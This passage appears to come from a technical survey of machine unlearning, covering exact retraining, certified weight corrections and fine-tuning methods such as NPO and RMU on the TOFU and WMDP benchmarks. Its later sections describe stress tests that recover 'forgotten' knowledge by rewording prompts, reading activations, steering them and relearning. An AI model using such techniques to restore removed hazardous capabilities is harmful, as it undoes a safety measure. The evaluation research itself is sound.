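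Removing data from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is not as simple as taking out experts. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that the data to be forgotten activated many experts at once in DeepSeek and Qwen models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move dangerous knowledge into added experts and then remove them. Its best results depend on further approximate unlearning after the removal, so it does not offer FlexOlmo's guarantee. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers must plan for structural removal before training and cannot add it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

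According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the Danish Foundation Models project has built an architecture on FlexOlmo's design to combine the expertise of several institutions without pooling their sensitive data.

### Data kept outside the weights

Some methods avoid putting the data into weights. Ginart and colleagues call this laziness, because the program postpones the work until somebody asks a question. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the program stores all the labelled examples and classifies a new one by looking up the most similar. Deleting a record takes effect from the next answer. A language model can work in a similar way if it searches a store of documents and reads the relevant ones before it answers. These methods use more memory, and they answer more slowly because the program searches the store every time.

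The search usually depends on a trained network that turns each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. If the deleted record was also used to train that network or the language model, its influence remains there. Copies of the record in backups and saved answers based on it also remain. An external store therefore works best for data that the developer has kept out of training. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples, with a model that unlearns by deleting stored keys.

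### The same information in other records

Even a perfect retraining removes only the records listed for deletion, and other records may contain the same information. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested this by adding altered versions of some training pictures to the dataset. They retrained the model from scratch without one of the original pictures, then used an attack that reconstructs training images from a model's weights. The attack still produced a close likeness of the deleted picture when the dataset held altered versions of it, but no longer produced anything like it when there were none.

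Xu and colleagues also trained language models on questions and answers with many paraphrases. After unlearning one version, the models could still largely answer the question. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they tested only approximate methods, which may explain part of the failure. Wei and colleagues' experiments with paraphrased biographies suggest that the paraphrases alone could be enough to cause it.

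Xu and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch can fail to unlearn. If the retrained model is the standard for unlearning, this is impossible, because any remaining influence comes from other records. The disagreement is about what a deletion request covers. Somebody who withdraws consent for one photograph may be satisfied when that photograph no longer affects the model, but somebody who wants a secret forgotten will not be satisfied if a paraphrase of it stays in the data. Xu and colleagues suggest deleting similar examples as well, which gets better results in their tests. But those examples may belong to people who never asked for deletion, and somebody has to decide how similar an example must be before it is deleted.

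This difficulty in deciding what to delete is central to Bogen and colleagues' case against relying on unlearning. If a person asks a company to remove their pictures from an image model, the company must decide whether to also remove family photographs and street scenes with that person in the background. If it removes too few images, information about the person stays in the model, but removing every image they appear in also discards much that nobody objected to.

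They also support their argument about Spiderman with the real case of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because they include people's own photographs of the character. The argument also applies to private facts that appear in no remaining record. If a model is retrained without one person's medical data but with data on many similar people, a user who types in that person's age and address may still get a good guess at their health.

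This objection is convincing for famous characters and for facts that can be inferred from general patterns, but weaker for isolated facts. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might still produce a deleted phone number, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. But a model can produce any number by chance, which reveals nothing unless the model links the number to the right person more often than chance would. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, retraining worked when the deleted picture had no near-duplicates. The objection applies mainly to people who expect removal to control outputs. Bogen and colleagues also accept that removal may be enough when the complaint is about consent, even if the model can still infer things about the person from data it was allowed to use.

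### Models descended from the old one

Data also leave traces in anything made from the model before the deletion. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of an old one. The new model depends on the old model's training records through those outputs, even if its own dataset contains none of them. Retraining the old model without the deleted records doesn't remove their influence from the new model.

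As a small example of the problem, suppose someone takes the mean of 4, 7, 9 and 12, which is 8, and uses it as a data point in a second calculation. If the owner of the 12 withdraws it, the mean falls to 6.67, but the second calculation still uses 8 until somebody replaces it.

Cao and Yang call everything derived from a piece of data its lineage, and argue that a system should track the lineage and remove all of it. For a distilled model, this would mean retraining the model it was distilled from, generating that model's outputs again and retraining the distilled model on them. If the lineage spans several companies, they would have to cooperate, which is hard to imagine for models that thousands of people have downloaded and adapted. Lineage can also increase the retraining needed within a single model. In FlexOlmo, every expert starts as a copy of part of the public model and trains alongside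 it, so exactly removing one page from the public data would mean retraining the public model and then asking every data owner to retrain their expert.

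## Removing data by a calculated correction to the weights

A developer can try to calculate how retraining without the deleted data would change the weights, then apply that change directly instead of retraining. For a few simple models, this gives exactly the retrained weights. For most models it leaves an error, which adding random noise can hide.

### The Newton update

Suppose training has found the weights θ with the lowest total loss. The loss is flat at its lowest point, so the gradients of the n examples cancel out:

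∇ℓ₁(θ) + ∇ℓ₂(θ) + … + ∇ℓₙ(θ) = 0

Without example n, the remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓₙ(θ). The loss on the retain set therefore slopes at θ, and its lowest point is somewhere else. How far away depends on how fast the slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights, gives this rate. If the rate stayed constant, the slope would reach zero after a move of H⁻¹∇ℓₙ(θ), so

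θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹∇ℓₙ(θ)

Here H is the Hessian of the retained loss at θ. The update is one step of Newton's method for minimizing that loss, and statisticians call the added term the influence function of the example. For several deletions, the formula uses the sum of the deleted examples' gradients. It applies to a loss that sums over the examples. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) gives the version for m deletions from a loss that averages over them, in which H is also an average and the correction has an extra factor of 1/(n − m).

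For ridge regression, which fits a line and penalises large weights, the update gives the same result as retraining, because the loss is quadratic and its slope therefore changes at a constant rate. Let the line be y = wx, let each point add ½(wx − y)² to the loss, and let the penalty be ½w². The best w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the x² plus 1 for the penalty. For the points (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 5), this is 16/(7 + 1) = 2. To delete (2, 5), we divide its gradient at w = 2, which is x(wx − y) = 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, by the retained Hessian, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and add the result to w. This gives 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. Retraining on the other three points gives 6/4, which is also 1.5.

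Suriyakumar and Wilson save time by using the Hessian of the original data for every deletion request, so they invert it only once. Here that Hessian is 8, and the update would stop at 1.75, halfway to the right answer. With thousands of examples per weight, the Hessians of the original and remaining data would hardly differ.

### The error that remains

Logistic regression predicts a probability, and its loss is not quadratic. Suppose four people answer a question, three with yes and one with no. A model with one weight w gives the probability of a yes as p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The best fit is p = 3/4, so w = ln 3, about 1.099. If one person who said yes withdraws, retraining on the other three answers gives p = 2/3 and w = ln 2, about 0.693.

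The gradient of the deleted answer is p − 1 = −0.25. Each of the three remaining answers adds p(1 − p) = 0.1875 to the Hessian, for a total of 0.5625. The update gives 1.099 − 0.25/0.5625 = 0.654, which is 0.039 below the retrained value of 0.693. A second Newton step comes within 0.0003 of that value. The error is also smaller with more data. With 300 yeses and 100 noes, a single step after one deletion misses by about 0.000003.

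The small and large datasets both lead to a trained weight of 1.099, but after the same deletion the correct weight is 0.693 for the small one and 1.095 for the large one. The model and the deleted answer alone are therefore not enough to calculate the correction. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves limits of this kind for several standard learning methods. It concludes that a model may have to store more about its training data than ordinary learning keeps in order to unlearn without access to the retain set.

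### Hiding the error with noise

At the corrected weight of 0.654, the loss on the three remaining answers has a gradient of −0.026, whereas a retrained model would have a gradient of zero. Anyone who holds the retained data could compute this gradient and see that the model was not simply retrained. In a model with many weights, the gradient's direction could also reveal something about the deleted example.

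Guo and colleagues hide the leftover gradient by adding a random term b · w to the loss before training, with b drawn once and kept secret. If the loss in the example had included 0.026 × w, retraining would have given exactly 0.654. Every corrected model is likewise the exact result of retraining with a slightly different b. If b comes from a wide enough distribution, the original b and the slightly different one are almost equally likely, and an investigator can't tell correction from retraining.

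For normally distributed noise, the required standard deviation is

c × (largest leftover gradient) / ε, with δ = 1.5 × e^(−c²/2)

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. The leftover gradients of successive deletions add up, and the noise chosen at training time sets a limit on their total. After each deletion, the program adds a computed bound on the new leftover gradient to a running total. When the total would exceed the limit, the developer retrains with fresh noise.

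Guo and colleagues tested this on a million pictures of scenes from the LSUN collection. A network trained on public photographs turned each picture into a list of numbers, and they trained linear classifiers on those lists. To support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, they accepted a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the classifiers took 124 seconds. The certificate covers the whole system only if nobody asks to delete any of the public photographs. On handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections and so used up the budget fastest. The actual leftover gradients were far smaller than the computed bounds, so a tighter analysis could allow more deletions with the same amount of noise.

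Another weakness is that the update corrects only the weights. Developers usually pick settings such as the strength of the penalty by trying several values on the data and keeping the best. They might have picked a different value without the deleted example, but the update keeps the old one. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate methods proposed up to 2022 fail to unlearn when settings are chosen this way.

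### How many deletions a model can absorb

Even exact unlearning can make a model less accurate. Suppose 1,000 flips of a fair coin give 500 ones and 500 zeros, and the model is their mean, 0.5. If the people who contributed 200 of the ones withdraw their data, exact unlearning changes the model to 300/800 = 0.375, a poor estimate of the coin's true probability.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use an example like this to argue for measuring performance on new data. They define deletion capacity as the largest number of examples an algorithm can unlearn with an (ε, δ) guarantee while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even when the examples are chosen to do the most harm. They prove that for some problems deletion capacity can't exceed a fixed fraction of the n training examples, even if the algorithm has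 access to all the retained data.

*Remember What You Want to Forget: Algorithms for Machine Unlearning* (Sekhari et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that applies a Newton update and then adds noise to the corrected weights, so the original model needs no noise. The algorithm uses stored summaries of the data instead of the data. The proof covers convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. For a model with d weights trained on n examples, the deletion capacity, meaning the number of examples that can be deleted while the model stays accurate on new data, is about n/d^(1/4). It is about n/√d for algorithms that rely on differential privacy and ignore which examples they are deleting. With a million examples and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, these capacities are about 100,000 and 10,000 deletions. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine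 Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later determined exactly how the capacity of the privacy-based algorithms scales.

The Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, so the Newton update is practical only for small models. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary gradient descent instead, and proves that this method's deletion capacity does not shrink as the number of weights grows.

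Gradient descent also keeps errors from building up. In descent-to-delete, by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, the developer starts from the current weights after each request, takes a fixed number I of gradient steps on the remaining data, and publishes the result with normal noise added to every weight. The main proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least at some minimum rate μ in every direction. It also limits how steep the loss can be (at most L for any example) and how fast its gradient can change. Under these conditions one deletion moves the lowest point by at most about 4L/(μn), even if the dataset has shrunk to half its size, and each gradient step multiplies the distance to the lowest point by a factor γ below 1. After any number of requests, the distance is at most

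(4L / μn) × γᴵ / (1 − γᴵ)

If each step halves the distance between the weights and their target (γ = ½), five steps per request keep that distance below 1/31 of the most that a single deletion can move the target. The noise only has to hide this distance, so neither the noise nor the work per deletion has to grow with the number of requests. In Guo and colleagues' method, by contrast, errors add up until the next retraining.

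The developer must keep the noiseless weights as the starting point for the next request, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone who sees them. Neel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version that stores only the noisy weights. This version needs somewhat more steps per request and works only for strongly convex losses. For other convex losses, they add a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex, which reduces accuracy.

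### When there are as many weights as examples

A single Newton step is accurate only when there are many examples for each weight. In the logistic example, which had one weight, the step missed by 0.039 with four answers and by 0.000003 with 400. If the number of weights grows as fast as the number of examples, more data no longer reduces the error in this way, because each example remains an important part of the evidence for some combination of weights, and deleting it noticeably changes the curvature there.

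The noise also becomes a problem as the number of weights grows. Independent noise of size s on each of p weights has a total length of about s√p, which is 1,000 times s for a million weights. Hiding an otherwise harmless error may therefore take enough noise to spoil the predictions.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear and logistic regression and related models with a penalty, when the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion. In this setting, one Newton step followed by noise is unreliable even for a single deletion. Two steps are enough for a fixed number of deletions, because the second leaves a much smaller error for the noise to hide. The method can also handle a number of deletions that grows with the dataset, as long as it grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of examples, but this may take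 more than two steps.

This fixes the method for large convex models but requires a second Hessian. It doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists machine unlearning among the topics that still need work in that field.

### Rewinding a neural network

A neural network's loss has many low points, and a network retrained without one example might end up at a different one, so moving the weights to the nearest low point does not guarantee a match with the retrained network. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) instead puts an upper bound on how far apart the original training run and a run without the deleted data could have drifted.

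The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent, keeps the checkpoint from K steps before the end, and publishes the final weights with noise added. To delete data, the developer loads the checkpoint, repeats the last K steps on the retain set, and adds noise again. Without a saved checkpoint, it is possible to reconstruct one by solving for each earlier step in turn. The proof doesn't need a convex loss, but it assumes that no example's gradient is longer than G and that gradients change at a rate of at most L. It also assumes that every step uses the entire dataset, with a small learning rate η. For m deletions out of n examples, the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of

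σ = (2mG / Ln) × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

When m is much smaller than n, h(K) is approximately (1 + ηL)ᵀ − (1 + ηL)ᴷ. It falls to zero when K = T, which is full retraining, but most of the decrease may come only as K approaches T. For example, if ηL = 0.01 and T = 1,000, repeating half of the training reduces the required noise by less than 1%, and repeating nine tenths reduces it by 37%. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which every step magnifies the difference between the two runs.

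Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a small network that predicts the length of hospital stays and on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, trained to tell male from female celebrities. They measured how often each model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In their main comparison, the hospital model's score went from 0.732 to 0.733. The face model's score fell from 0.984 to 0.953 after 74% of the training was repeated, while full retraining kept it at 0.984.

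This comparison used the same noise of 0.01 for every method instead of calculating the amount from a chosen ε, so the face model has no certificate at a stated strength. Mu and Klabjan also estimated G and L from samples and trained on large minibatches, which the theorem does not cover. They treat lower performance on the deleted data as a sign of forgetting. The rewound model scored 0.900 on the celebrities whose data was deleted, but the fully retrained model scored 0.946, so some of the drop is probably damage from the noise.

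### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, remove the assumptions about the loss by limiting each step directly. Their main method works as follows:

1. If the list of weights, treated as a vector, is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute a gradient on a minibatch of retained data and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
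3. Take a step with learning rate γ, optionally pulling the weights towards zero, and add normal noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are complete, then fine-tune on the retain set without noise.

Without the pull towards zero, the noise needs a variance of

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed in each, provided the learning rate is small enough. In a variant, the developer shrinks the weights instead of the gradients at every step. The original network can come from any training method. The guarantee compares the result with a network trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy steps. That network is noisier than an ordinary retrained one.

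Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the training data from two networks, one with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10 images. They used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many epochs the CIFAR-10 network needed to reach a given accuracy after the deletion request.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Shrinking gradients | Shrinking weights |
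|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Both versions of noisy fine-tuning save 44% of the epochs when the target accuracy is 40%, but only 20 to 23% when it is 50%, which is still low for this dataset. In one run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues take this as evidence that useful information from the old network survived.

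Part of the saving may come from a favourable starting point for fine-tuning rather than from anything the old network had learned. The noise formula depends on the original network only through the limit C₀, so the paper's guarantee applies to any two starting networks, including one that has never been trained. With ε = 1, anything that almost always happens from one start must happen at least 37% of the time from the other. If the original network typically recovers quickly, an untrained network put through the same noisy steps must also do so in more than a third of runs.

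A further test used a ResNet-18 trained on public ImageNet pictures and then frozen, with three new layers trained on top. Unlearning changed only the new layers. It reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34 epochs. A version trained with differential privacy never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

Excluding models trained with differential privacy, which need no correction, the network with 20,000 weights appears to be the largest that was trained entirely on deletable data and has a correction certified at a stated ε. The frozen ResNet-18 is far larger, but its certificate again holds only if nobody withdraws an ImageNet picture. No such certificate exists for a language model with billions of weights. Koloskova and colleagues warn that their method may be harder to apply to very large models, because the noise does more damage as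 the number of weights grows.

### Predicting influence in large models

Researchers can predict quite well how deleting data would change a larger model's outputs. They use data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Older methods applied approximate influence functions to the finished model. Newer ones differentiate through the whole training process. They give each example a weight of 1 in the loss and compute how a slight change in that weight would affect the final output. This derivative is called a metagradient.

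In the first section's model of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 12, the metagradient of the model's final weight with respect to the example weight of the 4 is 0.25. The first step adds 2, and each of the three later steps halves that contribution, leaving 0.25. Lowering the example weight from 1 to 0 should therefore lower the final weight by 0.25, which exactly matches retraining. For a neural network the prediction is only approximate, because the result may not change linearly as the example weight goes from 1 to 0.

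Computing a metagradient means working backwards through every training step, which requires the intermediate models, but storing all of them would take too much space. The REPLAY method, as *GUILD* (2026) explains, saves only some checkpoints and repeats the steps between them to recover the other models as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters, after the training procedure was changed so that its results responded more smoothly to the data.

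*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses metagradients to predict how a particular model, with the random choices in its training fixed, would behave after any chosen deletion. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these predictions match the real effects almost perfectly. The method needs a forward and a backward pass through training for each test example, so retraining takes less compute to find the effect of a single deletion. MAGIC is more efficient for comparing many deletions, because the same metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. The 2026 paper is an attempt to reduce the compute needed for many test examples.

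MAGIC estimates how removing training data would change one output, such as the loss on a test question, but it doesn't change the model itself. To correct the weights in the same way, a developer would need to compute a separate metagradient for every weight, and the result would still contain an error with no proved bound.

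## Removing data by further training, and what stays in the representations

For a language model with billions of weights, retraining takes too much compute and nobody has a certified correction. Developers who want to remove something from such a model usually train it a little more, with a loss that works against what it learned from the forget set. Most of these losses have the form

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

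Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget term pushes the model away from the forget set, the retain term penalises it for getting worse on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two. The result is approximate unlearning with no proved bound on the forget set's remaining influence, so developers have to test the model to find out how much is left.

### TOFU and WMDP

Much of this testing uses one of two benchmarks. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Larger forget sets generally make the task harder, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). No model can have read about these authors elsewhere, and retraining takes little compute because researchers only need to fine-tune on the remaining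 authors.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question, researchers compute how probable each model makes some wrong answers relative to a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' figures. A value near 0 means a clear difference, and a value near 1 means the test found none.

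The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Models learned this knowledge in pretraining from documents that nobody has fully listed, so there is usually no model retrained without them to use as a comparison. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish TOFU, where the goal is to remove particular training data, from WMDP, where the goal is to remove a capability.

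### Gradient ascent

The simplest method reverses ordinary training. Let π_θ(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = average of log π_θ(x) over the forget set

so each step makes the forget set less probable. Without a retain term this is local unlearning, since it uses only gradients from the forget set, and how well it works then depends partly on when the deleted data came up in training.

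Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. For a single token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token has size 1 − p. This gradient shrinks in ordinary training as p rises, but gradient ascent lowers p, so the gradient grows from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. Since log p has no lower limit, the steps stay large long after the model has stopped producing the text, and they change weights that the model also uses for other text. A method called gradient difference is meant to counteract this by adding a retain term, which is ordinary training on retained data.

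### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the current model with the original one, π_ref, and minimises

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant. If we write r for π_θ(x)/π_ref(x), the loss on one text simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + r^β). Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA on that text multiplied by

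2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and this factor are both 1. With β = 0.1 and a text of 100 tokens, r falls to 10⁻¹⁰ and the factor to 0.18 once each token is about 21% less probable than at the start.

NPO derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. NPO keeps only the rejected answer. Other variants of DPO keep both and use "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues mainly used this version in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) because it discourages the model from inventing answers after unlearning. But the model may learn only to refuse, which it can do without losing any of the facts.

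### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a layer inside the model instead of on its outputs. The developer picks a layer, a random direction u and a scale c, and minimises

L_RMU = average over the forget set of the sum over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the pattern of activations for token t at that layer. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless pattern whatever the dangerous text was about. The retain term penalises changes to the activations for retained text. Nothing in the forget term refers to particular answers, so the method could succeed by scrambling the signal on its way through the model while the facts stay in other weights.

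Ataee and Triantafillou applied these methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They also tested the model on harmless questions from neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security. The table shows how far accuracy fell relative to the original model, and how much perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Dangerous questions | Harmless questions in nearby subjects | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
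|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −55% | −57% | about × 1,000 |
| Gradient difference | −55% | −59% | about × 100 |
| NPO | −29% | −16% | × 1.1 |
| RMU | −48% | −28% | × 1.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on the dangerous questions, but it also ruined the model in general, despite the retain term. NPO and RMU preserved performance on ordinary text but damaged it on subjects close to the target. After NPO, perplexity on harmless text from the nearby subjects rose by a factor of around 10³⁰, so the model could no longer continue a paragraph about biology, although it still answered most of the harmless multiple-choice questions.

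These results vary between models. RMU barely changed the larger Qwen3-32B, for example. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that using RMU against the cybersecurity questions lowered a general knowledge score from 65.1 to 52.8. Standard tests can also miss some of the damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for questions that the original model could answer but the unlearned one could not. In the worst case, 98.7% of their test cases got irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

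### What questions can recover

A model that no longer answers the test questions may still contain the knowledge. How much of it a tester can recover depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with the least access can only send questions.

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Microsoft Research, November 2026) publicised a stress test of this kind, which Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, which work through the prompt and don't change the weights, did badly on the standard score. The stress test covered the other four (NPO, its relatives SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU) and used the smallest forget set, which has two authors and 40 questions. A second language model reworded the questions in eight styles, such as role-play or an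 appeal to authority, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Without unlearning, the rate was 87.5%. Although three of the four methods scored above 0.9 on the standard test, all four left nearly as much information recoverable as in a model that had not unlearned anything.

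Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain unless the knowledge survived. When asked how one author's parents had influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced the long reference answer word for word. But the percentages probably overstate how much survived. A human reader agreed with the judge in only seven of ten cases. In one disagreement, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The right answer was a florist and a game developer, yet the judge scored the reply 0.739. Other answers are easy to guess, such as that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which Gupta and colleagues use as their example of a perfect recovery. They don't report how a model trained without the two authors does on the same prompts, and it would surely score well above zero.

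The recovery also took little cleverness. Even the plainest prompts, which mainly told the model to answer from its training data, had a success rate between 77.5% and 82.5%. This suggests that the weak point is forget quality, which compares probabilities on fixed answers and doesn't check what the model writes. With only 40 questions, a statistical test can also easily miss a difference. If deletion means matching the retrained model, the match has to hold for rewordings and other small changes to the input as well as for the original questions.

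Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered far less, with only 2.95% of the replies passing a threshold of word overlap with the right answer. The low rate may have little to do with unlearning. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned the TOFU facts in English scored 93 when asked in English, but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, before any unlearning. Unlearning in another language also had little effect on the English answers. Unlearning the facts in German lowered the English score by 17 points, compared with 90 for unlearning them in English. Someone whose details appear in several languages may therefore need them deleted in each one.

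A tester can learn more if the service reveals the probabilities of different answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model with no training in the subject would get some of these right because the wrong options sound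 less plausible, but probably not most of them.

### Reading the activations

Anyone who has the weights can also look at what happens between the question and the answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, did this for 398 publicly released models that had unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors. They asked about a forgotten author without giving the name. At several middle and late layers, they translated the activations into a ranking of words, using an average of how the later layers transform them. If part of the author's name appeared among the top ten words although the model never wrote it, they counted the author as accessible. They then placed each model on a scale between two reference points:

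score = (rate in the unlearned model − rate in the retrained model) / (rate in the original model − rate in the retrained model)

A score of 0 means no more access than a retrained model that never saw the forgotten authors, and a score of 1 means as much as before unlearning. The overall median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the retrained one. Fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know" left a median of 1.00, as one would expect if the model had only learned to refuse. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO, although the NPO models varied.

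The main version of this score detects names, and an author's name could appear even if the facts about the author were gone. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorised passages instead. One was the opening of a common software licence, which the small language model Pythia-70M can recite almost word for word. For this and several other passages, they wrote a control text in the same style that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe to tell memorised texts from controls using the model's activations, and tested it on a passage it had not been trained on, so that it could not succeed by recognising the words.

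The probe worked on every model tested. To allow for differences in wording, the researchers subtracted its accuracy at telling apart two control texts that the model had not memorised. The remaining advantage averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 over the layers of three models. In a small model that had memorised one planted sentence, the probe was still 100% accurate after each of five published unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

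Much of the probe's advantage may come from the architecture and the choice of texts, because a Pythia-70M with random weights, which has memorised nothing, still showed an advantage of 0.188, against 0.323 for the trained model in the same test. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe reads from one layer, the probe's advantage there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model recited the passages almost as well as before, so the trace is largely separate from whatever produces the text. A successful probe shows that a trace remains, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the passage.

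Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to link activations directly to recovery. They compared a model's activations for a question about a subject such as Harry Potter with those for the same question without the identifying names. The differences tend to point the same way across questions when the model knows the subject, and to scatter when it doesn't. This distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's fictitious authors in all ten models they tested. Across about 45 unlearned models, more scatter correlated with less recovery (about −0.5) when the tester put examples in the prompt. For other kinds of attack the relationship could be reversed, so a developer can't use the geometry as a single safety score.

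### Steering the activations

The evidence that a model retains unlearned knowledge is stronger if changing its activations brings the answers back. Xiang and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after unlearning and found that they differed mostly in the later layers. The earlier layers, which process meaning in a form shared by several languages, had hardly changed. They summarised the change as a single direction and shifted the unlearned model's activations along it while the model answered. This recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, and it worked across languages.

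The same shift can hardly contain the answers to many different questions, so the facts must still have been in the weights. The method is less useful as a practical attack, because finding the direction required the model from before the unlearning. If a company has only ever released the unlearned version, outsiders could not easily use the method, but the result shows that the weights may still contain the facts.

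Shone and Dunlap's study of the cybersecurity models points to something similar at the level of neurons. 新智元 reports that each model has about 460,000 neurons, and that in several models, resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. The methods seem to hide knowledge in two ways. Some build what amounts to a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation. With gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then get suppressed near the output. These four methods suppressed it partly by making some neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, and in one case hundreds of times.

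### Training the model again

A tester who can change the weights can run a relearning test, which trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that some tests put substantial new information into the model, so the knowledge may return because the test taught it again. It also shows that results vary a lot from task to task.

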